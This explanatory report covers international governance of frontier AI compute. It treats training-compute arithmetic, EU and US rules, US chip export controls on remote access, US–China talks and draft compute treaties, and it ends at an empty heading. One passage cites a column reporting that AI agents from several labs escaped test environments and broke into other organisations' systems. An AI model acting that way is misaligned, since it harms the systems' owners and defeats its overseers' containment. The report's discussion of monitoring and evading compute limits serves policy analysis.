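# International agreements on frontier AI compute, and what happens when parts are left to other bodies

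## What is frontier AI compute, and why would states govern it together?

Frontier AI compute is the computing power that developers use to train and run the most capable AI models. It comes from thousands of specialised chips working together in one building. Chips are easier to find and count than software, data or expertise, which is why many proposals for an international agreement on AI set their limits on compute. States have concluded no known treaty of that kind, so the debate draws mostly on draft texts, technical studies and the record of older treaties on subjects such as climate and chemical weapons. Anyone who drafts a compute treaty will have to decide what it should cover and what it can leave out, perhaps for another organisation to handle.

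### Training, inference and chips

A current AI model is a neural network, which is essentially a very long list of numbers, called parameters, and a recipe for combining them with an input to produce an output. Training sets those numbers. To train a language model, developers split an enormous body of text into tokens (words or parts of words), have the model predict each next token, and adjust the parameters slightly so that its later predictions improve. They call the main round pre-training. In later rounds, which take less computation, they tune the model to follow instructions or write code. Inference is the use of the finished model, as when someone types a question and the model computes an answer.

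Barnett (2026) writes in *The Closing Window* that training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, while a few can run a copy of it. Across all users, however, running models (inference) takes more compute than training them. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) concluded in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that most AI compute already went to inference, and they cite an estimate from Amazon's cloud business that inference made up 90% of its workload. A rule on training would therefore cover a small number of very large jobs, while a rule on inference would affect nearly every use of AI.

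The chips are mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), which perform many simple multiplications at the same time. Analysts usually measure other chips in "H100-equivalents", the number of Nvidia H100 GPUs with the same performance. A data centre is a building that supplies the chips with power, cooling and fast connections to each other. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Meta's Llama team, 2024) describes a single building with 24,000 GPUs, where the company used up to 16,000 H100s to train its largest model, Llama 3.1 405B. At 700 watts each, 16,000 H100s draw about 11 megawatts, not counting cooling.

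### The arithmetic of a training run

Compute is measured in FLOP, each of which is one arithmetic operation on real numbers. Training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train a model, while chip speed is the number of FLOP a chip can perform per second. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law-journal article, compares the total to the distance a car has travelled, so chip speed corresponds to the car's speed.

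A short formula gives the total for most language models:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here C is training compute, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The factor of six comes from *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020). To process one token, the model uses each parameter in roughly one multiplication and one addition, or 2N operations in total. Calculating how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about twice as many operations, 4N, which brings the total to 6N per token.

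Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens. Multiplying six by the number of parameters and the number of tokens gives about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, which matches Meta's figure. This formula ignores some of the work of relating each token to the ones before it, but for a model of this shape the fuller expression in Kaplan and colleagues adds only about 4%. For GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model with 175 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens, the formula gives 3.15 × 10^23 FLOP, and *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) lists 3.14 × 10^23. Llama 3.1 405B took about 120 times as much compute as GPT-3.

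One can also estimate this number from the hardware. Meta got about 400 trillion FLOP per second from each chip, about 41% of the theoretical maximum. At that rate, 16,384 chips would need to run continuously for around 67 days to reach 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. An inspector who knows how many chips a site holds, how fast they are and how long they ran can therefore calculate an upper limit on the training compute without seeing the code.

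Estimates from this formula depend on which parameters and which stages of development are counted. Many newer models use a "mixture of experts" design, in which only part of the network processes each token, so N should count only the active parameters. *UberWeb* (2026) lists a model called Trinity Large with 400 billion parameters, 13 billion of them active, and 17 trillion training tokens, which gives 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Using all 400 billion parameters would give a figure about thirty times higher, above that of Llama 3.1 405B. A treaty that referred only to "parameters" could cause this confusion. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* also finds no agreed standard for measuring training compute. Most estimates cover only the final pre-training run, whereas the EU's AI Act also counts later tuning and the generation of synthetic training data.

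### Why compute can be regulated

Sastry and colleagues made the fullest early case for governing AI through its hardware in February 2024. The nineteen authors came from OpenAI, several universities and policy institutes, and they did not all agree on which measures would be wise. Their case starts from the link between compute and ability. Kaplan and colleagues had found that a language model's prediction error falls as a power law in compute, with an exponent of about 0.05, so that ten times the compute lowers the error by roughly 11%. This small improvement held with great regularity over many orders of magnitude, and developers pursued it. The compute behind notable AI systems doubled about every six months from 2010. Prediction error is only a proxy for ability, though, and particular skills can appear abruptly. *The LLM Mirage* (2026) also objects that policy focuses on compute partly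 because chips are convenient for officials to inspect and license.

Governing compute also looks feasible because large clusters are hard to hide. They fill buildings up to the size of several football fields and use as much electricity as tens of thousands of American households. Sastry and colleagues cite an estimate that only about 140 data centres exceeded 100 megawatts in 2023. A determined state could still build underground, and satellite images show little about what the chips inside a data centre are computing.

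Compute is also excludable, meaning that whoever holds the chips can keep others from using them. Algorithms are not excludable once published. The US government tried to restrict access to the RSA encryption method in the 1970s and failed. Trained models are not excludable either, because the parameters of the top open models take up about one terabyte, according to Barnett, and fit on a portable drive.

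Compute can also be counted. Chips come in whole numbers and have measurable speed, memory and bandwidth, while researchers' talent has no comparable unit. Finally, very few companies can make the chips. When Sastry and colleagues wrote, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC produced the large majority of the most advanced ones, using lithography machines that only the Dutch firm ASML builds. Nvidia had over 90% of the market for designing data-centre GPUs. A regulator could track new chips from a handful of factories, which is much easier than finding chips that companies have already sold on.

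### What has changed since 2024

The physical description of AI compute remains fairly accurate. Barnett still finds that most AI computing power is in relatively few large data centres and that the supply chain is extremely concentrated. The assumption that a given amount of compute corresponds to a given level of danger has proved less accurate.

Better algorithms let developers reach the same ability with less compute each year. Sastry and colleagues expected this, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) calls it the most widely discussed structural threat to rules based on compute. Nobody knows the rate precisely. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites research finding that better algorithms had the same effect as doubling training compute every nine months, or multiplying it by about 2.5 each year. Barnett gives a range of published estimates, from 3 to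 60 times a year. At those rates, the compute needed to match Llama 3.1 405B would fall over two years from 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to between 4 × 10^24 and 1 × 10^22. The lower figure is about a thirtieth of the compute used to train GPT-3. A fixed number in a treaty could become obsolete before enough states had ratified the treaty, so somebody would need the authority to revise the number.

Developers have also learned to make models more capable after training by using more compute to run them. A model can produce a longer chain of reasoning before it answers, or make many attempts from which software picks the best. *Beyond Training* (2026) notes that this sometimes takes about as much compute as a small training run, and that current compute governance covers only training. Barnett is a little less worried about this, since dangerous amounts of inference might require large clusters that inspectors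 would already be watching. He worries more about distributed training, in which a developer splits one big run across many sites, each too small to attract attention.

### Why one state's limits may fail

If a single government capped training within its borders, developers could take the work elsewhere without moving a chip, since most of them rent compute over the internet. The best evidence comes from export controls, a different kind of limit that provokes a similar response. Chinese companies that could not buy the most advanced American chips rented computing power in other countries. On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department restricted the practice, according to *США обмежили віддалений доступ Росії та Китаю до передових чипів для суперінтелекту*, a Ukrainian-language report by the US government broadcaster Voice of America. American suppliers now need permission before they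 sell advanced chips to data centres that let Chinese companies use more than the equivalent of about 330 such chips. Exports to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, which the department considers likely points of diversion, also need licences. The United States can attempt this because it has leverage over the supply chain. Most governments have none, and American leverage may weaken. Sastry and colleagues noted in 2024 that some critics expected controls to speed up China's own chipmaking, though others replied that China had set out on that course long before.

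A state that slows its own developers also risks falling behind those that do not, Barnett argues, so almost any lasting restraint needs a way for states to check on each other. The Indian Express column *US and China are unlikely to limit the development of increasingly capable AI systems* describes the same problem among companies and countries, each waiting for the others to slow down. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expressed a similar concern about falling behind after President Trump met President Xi in Shenzhen in November 2026. He said that American laboratories had to keep their lead as the best defence against dangerous Chinese models, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. The argument that restraint means falling behind still rests on incentives, since no leading AI state is known to have capped its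 own training and then seen how its rivals responded.

Harm from an AI model can spread beyond the state that permitted its training. Sastry and colleagues give the examples of a model that helps design a pathogen or a computer virus, which could spread far beyond where someone ran the model. The Indian Express column adds recent cases in which AI agents from OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind and Meta escaped their test environments and broke into other organisations' systems. The column blames badly built test environments, and better testing might prevent the next case more cheaply than a ceiling on compute. Still, the cases show that a country can suffer from a model even if it had no say in the model's development.

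States with a common interest in governing compute are still some way from an agreement. Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen that humans should take part in military decisions that involve AI, but that agreement does not cover training. Days earlier, a channel for the two countries to warn each other of serious AI incidents was not yet working, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). The accord in that headline is meant to protect the chip supply chain from theft, smuggling and economic pressure, and its ten signatories set no limit on what anyone may train. Governments that would accept less assurance may not need a joint limit at all. Barnett concedes that comprehensive monitoring of training may have little relevance to a system based mainly on legal liability or on companies' own safety reports.

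### Deferral, exemption and offset

Even a strict compute treaty would leave something out, and there are different ways of doing so.

Deferral means leaving part of a treaty's subject to another body. For example, states could agree on a compute limit for training runs and ask ISO, the international standards organisation, to write the method for counting floating-point operations (FLOP). The climate treaties similarly left emissions from international aviation and shipping to the UN agencies for those industries.

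An exemption frees an activity, an actor or a quantity from a rule, whether or not another body takes charge of it. A treaty could exempt every cluster below a certain size, in line with Sastry and colleagues' advice to keep small-scale computing out of compute governance. Governments may also want a much more worrying exemption. Barnett says states may be unwilling to let anyone track the chips in their sensitive military data centres.

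An offset is a reduction made elsewhere that a party counts against its own excess. A state that exceeded its yearly allowance might pay a neighbour to leave enough chips idle to cut the neighbour's compute use by the same number of FLOP.

Exemptions, offsets and deferrals affect total compute differently. Exempt compute sits outside the limit and can grow without breaking any rule. An offset should hold the total steady while changing who does the computing, provided the neighbour would have used those chips. The effect of a deferral depends on the other body. The treaty may be no weaker if that body writes strict rules, but if it writes none, the states have in practice granted an exemption that isn't in their treaty.

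## Which international rules on frontier compute exist today?

As of December 2026, no known international agreement limits how much compute anyone may use to train an AI model. The binding rules that refer to compute are EU, national or state laws, though several also apply to companies abroad. EU and US state laws impose reporting and safety duties on developers of very large models, while US export controls restrict who can buy or rent advanced chips. Countries have also created several international forums to discuss AI, but none is known to have authority over compute.

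| Instrument | Legal force | Effect on compute |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Binding on developers that supply the EU market | Reports: developers must notify the Commission above 10^25 FLOP |
| California and New York frontier AI laws | Binding on the developers they cover | Reports: safety reporting duties start at 10^26 FLOP |
| US chip export controls | Binding, including on many foreign companies | Limits: restricts access for certain countries, with no cap on the total |
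| US–China dialogue and incident channel | Political commitment | Discusses AI risks |
| UN scientific panel and Global Dialogue | None | Discusses AI research and policy |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | Founding treaty, signed in July 2026 | Discusses AI cooperation |
| Council of Europe AI convention | Binding on states that ratify it, once in force | Neither limits nor reports |
| Network of AI safety institutes | None | Discusses testing methods |

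### Laws with a compute threshold

The EU's AI Act has special rules for general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", meaning large-scale risk to public health, safety or society. Under Article 51, a model is presumed to pose systemic risk once its training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing that threshold or learning that it will. Developers reserve their chips well in advance, so they will usually know before training ends. They may argue that a model above the threshold poses no systemic risk, and the Commission can designate a model below it as posing systemic risk.

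Training Llama 3.1 405B took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, nearly four times the EU AI Act's threshold. At the speed Meta achieved with 16,384 H100s, a training run would cross the threshold after about 18 days. Under the Act, the developer has to test the model, reduce the risks it finds, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents, but it can continue the run and train a model of any size.

The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself and require a company to restrict the model or withdraw it from the EU market. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also change the threshold through a delegated act, which takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states' Council objects. This lets the EU update the threshold as algorithms improve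 without renegotiating the whole law. However, the Act applies only to the EU market and excludes military and national-security uses.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, applies above 10^26 FLOP, ten times the EU figure. Developers above that threshold must publish a report when they release a model and report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish their safety framework and send the state summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments for models they use internally. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, uses the same compute threshold and gives developers 72 hours to report incidents.

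Llama 3.1 405B would exceed the EU's notification threshold but be exempt under both state laws. The EU also requires developers to record training compute in technical documentation that it can request, whereas the state laws use compute mainly to decide which developers they cover. At the federal level, President Biden ordered companies in 2023 to report training runs above 10^26 FLOP, and President Trump revoked that order in January 2025.

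### Export controls on chips and rented compute

Export controls are the strongest existing limit on compute because they can prevent a company from getting the chips at all. The United States has restricted the sale of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Nvidia's H200 was the most advanced chip Chinese buyers could get under licence, but that they were ordering very few, according to The Straits Times.

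Until recently the law was less clear about chips that Chinese companies rented abroad. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) closed most of that gap with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. The rule treats rented compute more like shipped chips, according to the bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred name for AI.

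Under the rule, anyone supplying the controlled chips needs a licence if they know that a data centre will use them to give certain foreign companies more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" (TPP). The rule applies to data centres anywhere in the world, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). It covers companies that are headquartered, or have a parent company headquartered, in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo. Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026) counts 22 countries, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea.

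TPP is a chip's maximum speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it works with. An H100 performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is roughly 15,800. The threshold therefore equals about 750 H100s. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports that TechCrunch calculated the same figure. Voice of America's lower figure of about 330 chips probably refers to newer Nvidia chips, which are a little more than twice as fast.

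The export threshold measures the speed of the available chips, while the EU threshold measures the total computation in a training run, so converting between them requires assuming a running time. If 750 H100s ran for a year at the efficiency Meta achieved, they would perform about 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP. This total is just below the EU's threshold. It is also a quarter of the compute used to train Llama 3.1 405B and about thirty times that used for GPT-3. A company that stays within the export limit can therefore train a substantial model if it is willing to wait, especially as algorithms improve.

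A company also can't easily get around the limit by splitting a run across several sites. Morrison Foerster says the threshold covers "linked data centers", which share resources and balance their workloads as one system. Buildings used together to train one model would probably count as linked. Unconnected data centres rented for separate jobs might not, and the firm advises companies to consider commenting on how BIS adds up capacity before the public comment period ends on 19 January 2027.

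The rule can also apply to chips that a data centre already owns. According to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), the operator needs a licence if it later starts providing enough compute to a restricted customer. Operators that were already serving such customers have 90 days, until about 17 February 2027, to get one. Suppliers must ask data centres who their customers are and who owns them, and must treat a refusal to answer as a warning sign. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) adds that the rule covers the use of rented chips to train models for restricted companies. Otherwise, a Chinese firm could pay an intermediary to do the training and hand over the result. Commercial recommender systems, such as those that suggest products to online shoppers, are exempt, but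 their operators must report that they use the exception.

It is unclear how much of this will survive. BIS used to advise that supplying computing capacity fell outside its rules, because the supplier sends the customer no goods, software or technology. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the bureau had also supported a bill to give it authority over remote access, apparently because it believed the law had to change first. BIS now calls the control "a logical extension of existing controls", as quoted by The Vanguard USA. A company challenging the rule in court could cite the bureau's earlier advice.

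The same rule formally abolished the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration had issued in January 2025. The Diffusion Rule would have required licences for advanced chips going to any country, with conditions that depended on the destination and the amount of compute. It would have been much closer to a worldwide system for allocating compute, but the United States never enforced it. Its abolition also removed controls on the weights (parameters) of certain AI models.

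Export controls limit access for certain buyers but do not cap what American companies may train. One government can change them without consulting anyone else. President Trump said in November that he wanted only "older chips" to go to China and would also be willing to have no sales at all, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). He acknowledged that China could make its own chips if America stopped selling. At the same briefing, he said he would not allow American companies to build data centres abroad. If that became policy, it would bring more of the world's compute under US jurisdiction.

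Other governments may respond with their own rules. Malaysia's trade minister said data centres there would have to disclose their GPU imports and power use, The Vanguard USA reports. This would give Malaysia a record of chips and electricity, but not of individual training runs. China's foreign and commerce ministries both opposed the rule on remote access, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), and the commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. Controls that one side imposes on the other could make it harder for the two to agree on a limit that binds both.

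### The US–China dialogue

Despite this dispute, Beijing confirmed in May 2026 that the two governments would hold a formal dialogue on AI, according to the South China Morning Post's *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms* (2026). Bessent and Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng led the first round in the United States in September, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (2026) from the Taiwanese news site udn.

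Trump and Xi endorsed the process at their Washington summit later that month. The White House's fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), announced a channel for communicating about AI incidents (The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel*, 2026) and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). China Economic Net's commentary *共促全球人工智能健康有序发展* (2026), which repeats Beijing's wording, refers to a "China–US artificial intelligence dialogue" on AI's risks and benefits and to a channel for AI incidents. The two sides appear to be using different names for the same arrangement, and neither description mentions a limit on training or a duty to report compute.

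Bessent said on 10 November that the purpose was for the governments to share their methods for testing AI and create a direct channel to alert each other to serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Such a channel could help if, say, an AI agent from one country broke into computers in the other. But it would help only after something had gone wrong, and neither government would learn from it what the other was training.

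The next round was due on 27 November, according to udn. No public account of that meeting, or any result from it, is known. Three days beforehand, Gilad Abiri (2026) suggested in the Caixin column *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* that the governments next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. Such rules would not necessarily limit the compute used in training.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump afterwards announced that they would establish "joint guardrails" on AI, but gave no details of their contents or when officials would negotiate them, KJZZ reported. The Chinese account included promises of closer cooperation on AI and an action plan for the wider relationship, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. VOA noted in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* that even the leaders'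 agreement that humans should take part in military decisions appears in no written statement from the talks. Without a text, either side would struggle to show that the other had broken a commitment.

### International organisations and conventions

The United Nations has two new bodies for AI, but neither can make rules. The General Assembly created a scientific panel of forty experts in 2025 to summarise research for governments without recommending particular policies. According to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026), the panel's first report informed the first session of the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which was held in Geneva in the summer of 2026 and open to all 193 member states. The panel can help governments agree on the facts about compute and risk, and the Dialogue lets smaller countries comment on them.

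China has gone further in building an organisation, but apparently not in regulating compute. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai establishing the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). It will be an independent intergovernmental organisation that promotes international cooperation and helps keep AI "beneficial, safe and fair", according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). The founders include China, Russia, Kazakhstan, Pakistan, Indonesia and Brazil. China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) reports that WAICO is outside the UN system, although UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing.

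When WAICO launched, President Xi offered 5,000 training places over five years to people from developing countries. This emphasis on access may appeal to states that have little compute and are more interested in obtaining it than in capping it. Two founders, Indonesia and Brazil, are also on the new US list of countries whose chip imports need a licence. Published accounts of WAICO's aims mention no compute limits, inspections or reporting duties. A later agreement could in principle give it such tasks, but these accounts do not name the United States as a founder, so WAICO would be poorly placed to monitor most American compute.

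The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, opened its own AI convention for signature in 2024. The convention obliges its parties to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law when they use AI, but it excludes national security. It takes effect only after five signatories have ratified it, including at least three of the Council's member states. Even then, it would have little effect on compute, because it contains no compute threshold or cap and no duty to report training.

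Government AI safety institutes, which test advanced models, cooperate more informally. In November 2024, nine countries and the EU launched a network of them, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its members compare testing methods and run joint exercises, but they cannot order a developer to do anything. China was not among the founding members, so the network does not connect the United States and China, the two countries whose agreement a compute treaty would need most.

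### What governments and companies want

Trump announced future guardrails with Xi, but he also said at the APEC summit in Shenzhen that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" the technology, according to VOA. He called AI "almost completely good" and added that people had to watch it. These statements are compatible if the guardrails turn out to be narrow promises between two governments, such as keeping weapons under human control. They are much harder to reconcile with an international body that caps training.

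Much stricter rules have some support in Congress. VOA quotes one House member, Democrat Yassamin Ansari, who wants Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban artificial superintelligence. But a domestic pause would still leave the problem of what other countries do.

China's leaders speak more favourably about international governance. Xi told Trump in Shenzhen that the two countries should coordinate against AI's safety risks and keep the technology under human control, according to Global Times. In July he had objected to stretching the idea of national security in AI and to putting one country's security above others', according to InfoCom's Greek report *Συμφωνία 29 χωρών για νέο οργανισμό διεθνούς συνεργασίας στην AI* (2026). When the United States and nine partners signed their supply-chain accord in November, Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning called AI a common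 asset of humanity and criticised closed, exclusive groups, according to China News Service's *外交部：关于中美元首会晤双方保持着沟通* (2026). These statements are compatible with joint safety rules, but they do not propose a compute cap. With less access to advanced chips, China might also suspect that a cap would preserve America's lead.

Some company leaders have asked for a slower pace. In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress within the industry and cooperating globally, the news agency ANI reported. Anthropic committed only to the first step, which it could take without waiting for its competitors. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, warned in November against a "handover" of society to AI and wrote that researchers would have to leave their current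 path, VOA reported. Neither man's position is a binding limit, and a company that slowed down alone would have the same fear of falling behind that discourages governments.

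## What would a treaty limiting frontier compute contain?

Researchers, rather than governments, wrote the known drafts of a compute treaty. Most of these drafts set a threshold of training compute, above which some would ban training runs and others would audit them. Two others would deny chips or market access to countries with weak AI rules.

### Four designs

The simplest design is a ban on training above a compute ceiling. In 2023 Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil proposed a treaty with a ceiling of 10^21 FLOP, according to Scholefield, Martin and Barten's *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of such proposals. Its members would meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the ceiling. This ceiling is very low. GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, took twice as much compute to train, according to Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for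 AI* (2024). A low ceiling leaves room for algorithms to improve before anyone can train a dangerous model beneath it, but it would probably also prohibit much ordinary academic research.

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a much more detailed ban on training runs above 10^24 FLOP. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which expects superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans at every mental task, to cause human extinction if anyone builds it with present methods. Their draft has fifteen articles with commentary, and it shows better than any other proposal how much besides training a ban on large training runs would have to regulate.

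Scholefield and colleagues prefer a threshold that triggers audits. Under their Conditional AI Safety Treaty, auditors would examine a large model, the developer's information security and how the company is run. An international network of AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development if it found the risks unacceptable. The existing institutes have no such authority, so the treaty would have to grant it.

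The audits may be the bigger problem. Scholefield and colleagues acknowledge that testing AI models is an immature science. Small changes in the wording of a question can alter the results significantly, and the UK's institute has said that its tests cannot certify a system as safe. They also cite the researcher Righetti, who points out that a model that fails a test of some dangerous ability is probably safe in that respect, while one that passes may still be harmless, because answering questions about biology is much easier than helping a novice make a weapon. Righetti wants tests that would convince policymakers of a danger, whereas Miotti and Wasil want developers to prove that their models are safe. With tests this inconclusive, whoever bears the burden of proof will usually lose, so a treaty would have to decide who bears it as carefully as it sets the threshold.

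Under Belfield's proposal, each government would regulate its own AI developers, an international agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) would check the national rules, and only states that passed could import advanced chips. Companies would at first have to notify their government before a very large training run, and might later need its approval both to start the run and to release the model. Belfield thinks this is feasible because so few companies are involved. Many steps in the AI chip supply chain have one to three manufacturers, while each item the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls has between 6 and 59. Access to imported chips is a much weaker incentive for a state that can make its own, and China is building that capacity.

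Belfield expects the threshold, which he puts at 10^26 FLOP, to rise over time so that it covers only the few largest models. A treaty meant to keep everyone below a dangerous level of ability would need its threshold to fall as algorithms improve. If negotiators only told a technical body to "update" the number, that body would decide whether the threshold rises or falls, which is the most important decision in the treaty.

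Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, propose an International AI Organization that would certify jurisdictions. It would check whether a country's laws and regulators meet minimum standards, and leave the national regulators to deal with companies. The models are the UN agencies for aviation and shipping (ICAO and IMO) and the Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering. Certified countries would ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries, and could refuse to sell those countries chips. The organisation could also make these trade restrictions a condition of certification. A country that kept trading freely with an uncertified one would then risk its own certificate, so governments could avoid enforcing the rules only by coordinating, which is normally what enforcement requires.

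This design covers only civilian AI. Trager and colleagues exclude systems that states build for their armed forces or intelligence services, because they expect military arms control to take longer. A defence ministry could therefore train a model that the standards forbid a company to train. The design would also require customs officers to know which AI system had contributed to a product, which is rarely visible in the product.

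| Design | What it restricts | Who decides | Why states might join |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban (Scher and colleagues) | Training above 10^24 FLOP, unmonitored chips and some research | The United States and China, by consensus | Only members may keep large chip clusters; others face sanctions or, at worst, force |
| Audits (Scholefield and colleagues) | Training above a threshold, if the risk is unacceptable | A network of AI safety institutes | Assurance that rivals face the same audits |
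| Chip access (Belfield) | Chip imports by states without approved rules | National regulators, under an international agency | Advanced chips |
| Certification (Trager and colleagues) | Trade with uncertified jurisdictions | An international organisation sets standards and states enforce them | Access to members' markets and chips |

### Limits on training

The draft by Scher and colleagues divides training into three bands by compute. Anyone may train a model with less than 10^22 FLOP. Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, developers must first submit their code, data and estimated total compute. They may use only techniques on an approved list, and they need written permission from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Above 10^24 FLOP, training is illegal unless the treaty's technical body makes an exception.

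Under the draft treaty, training GPT-3, which took about 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP, would have required permission. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, which took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, would have been illegal, and Llama 3.1 405B used 38 times the permitted maximum. The ban would not apply to models that already exist. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more than 10^24 FLOP, and a treaty could not recall the many whose parameters developers have published. The draft would ban further training of any existing model above 10^24 FLOP if that training used more than 10^23 FLOP. It has no rule for adding up successive rounds of training on one model, so a developer might try to split a large round into several legal ones.

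Scher and colleagues set the ceiling below what leading developers already used, because nobody knows how much compute produces a dangerous model and because they expected algorithms to improve before a treaty took effect. Their precedent for limits below existing levels is the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which required the naval powers to scrap dozens of large warships. They would rather limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it.

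The draft also prevents developers from halving their counted compute by switching number formats. Chips can perform about twice as many operations per second with 8-bit numbers as with the more precise 16-bit ones. The draft counts either the actual operations or their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher. It leaves other definitions, including the precise meaning of "AI chip", to annexes not yet written.

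### The 16-chip rule

To prevent people from secretly exceeding the limit on training, the draft requires the owners of any cluster above 16 H100-equivalents to keep it in a declared and monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would rarely affect hobbyists. It covers chips that are in the same place, have fast connections between them or work together on one job. It also limits the cluster's total memory, to make it harder to spread a training run over many small sites.

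At full speed, sixteen H100s perform about 1.6 × 10^16 operations per second on 16-bit numbers. In practice a training run might achieve half of that, or 8 × 10^15 useful FLOP per second. Dividing each threshold by this speed gives the time that a secret run would need:

- 10^22 FLOP, where monitoring begins, takes about 1.25 million seconds, or two weeks.
- 10^23 FLOP, the limit for further training of existing models, takes almost five months.
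- 10^24 FLOP, the limit for new models, takes about four years.

Scher and colleagues assume 8-bit numbers and so get shorter times of 7.3 days for 10^22 FLOP and two years for 10^24. They accept that someone could pass the lowest threshold on undeclared chips, but argue that passing the highest would be impractical. Four years is a long time to keep a training run secret, and the resulting model would be out of date by the end. Five months is much easier, so the draft is weaker against people who improve an existing open model than against those who train one from scratch.

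At the same efficiency, a cluster of about 750 H100s, the limit in the new American export rule, would reach 10^24 FLOP in about a month. A limit of 16 chips allows far less compute, but inspectors would have to look for much smaller clusters, and according to the draft's commentary, those below 100 chips may be quite difficult to find.

### Who would be in charge

An Executive Council would govern the treaty, with the United States and China as its first and perhaps only members. It would make decisions by consensus, so either country could block any decision. The council would appoint the head of a technical body, which would coordinate inspections and maintain the definitions, thresholds and list of approved techniques. If delay would be dangerous, the head of that body could change a threshold immediately, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the council approved it.

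This arrangement lets specialists act quickly while the two most important states, the United States and China, keep control. But if the two disagreed, the old limit would return, even if a new algorithm had made it far too high. They would also have to agree before any short-notice inspection of a suspicious site, so each could veto an inspection of its own territory. Scher and colleagues expect both countries to rely on their own intelligence services as well.

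Other members would have much less say. They could recommend amendments, but only the council could adopt them, and adopted amendments would bind every member. In return, members could keep and buy AI chips under supervision, but the treaty would deny outsiders both the chips and the machines for making them. Taiwan, home of the chipmaker TSMC, could take part without signing. It already accepts IAEA inspections through an agreement with the agency and the United States, though it does not belong to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT).

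If a state tried to build superintelligence anyway, even one that had never joined the treaty, members could impose sanctions and, as a last resort, sabotage or bomb its data centres. The draft describes such attacks as self-defence and forbids members to retaliate against any that meet its conditions. Scher and colleagues argue that states would act this way regardless and that written conditions would discourage abuse. A nuclear-armed state might still respond as it would to any other attack on its territory, especially if it had never accepted the treaty.

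### Better algorithms and the ban on research

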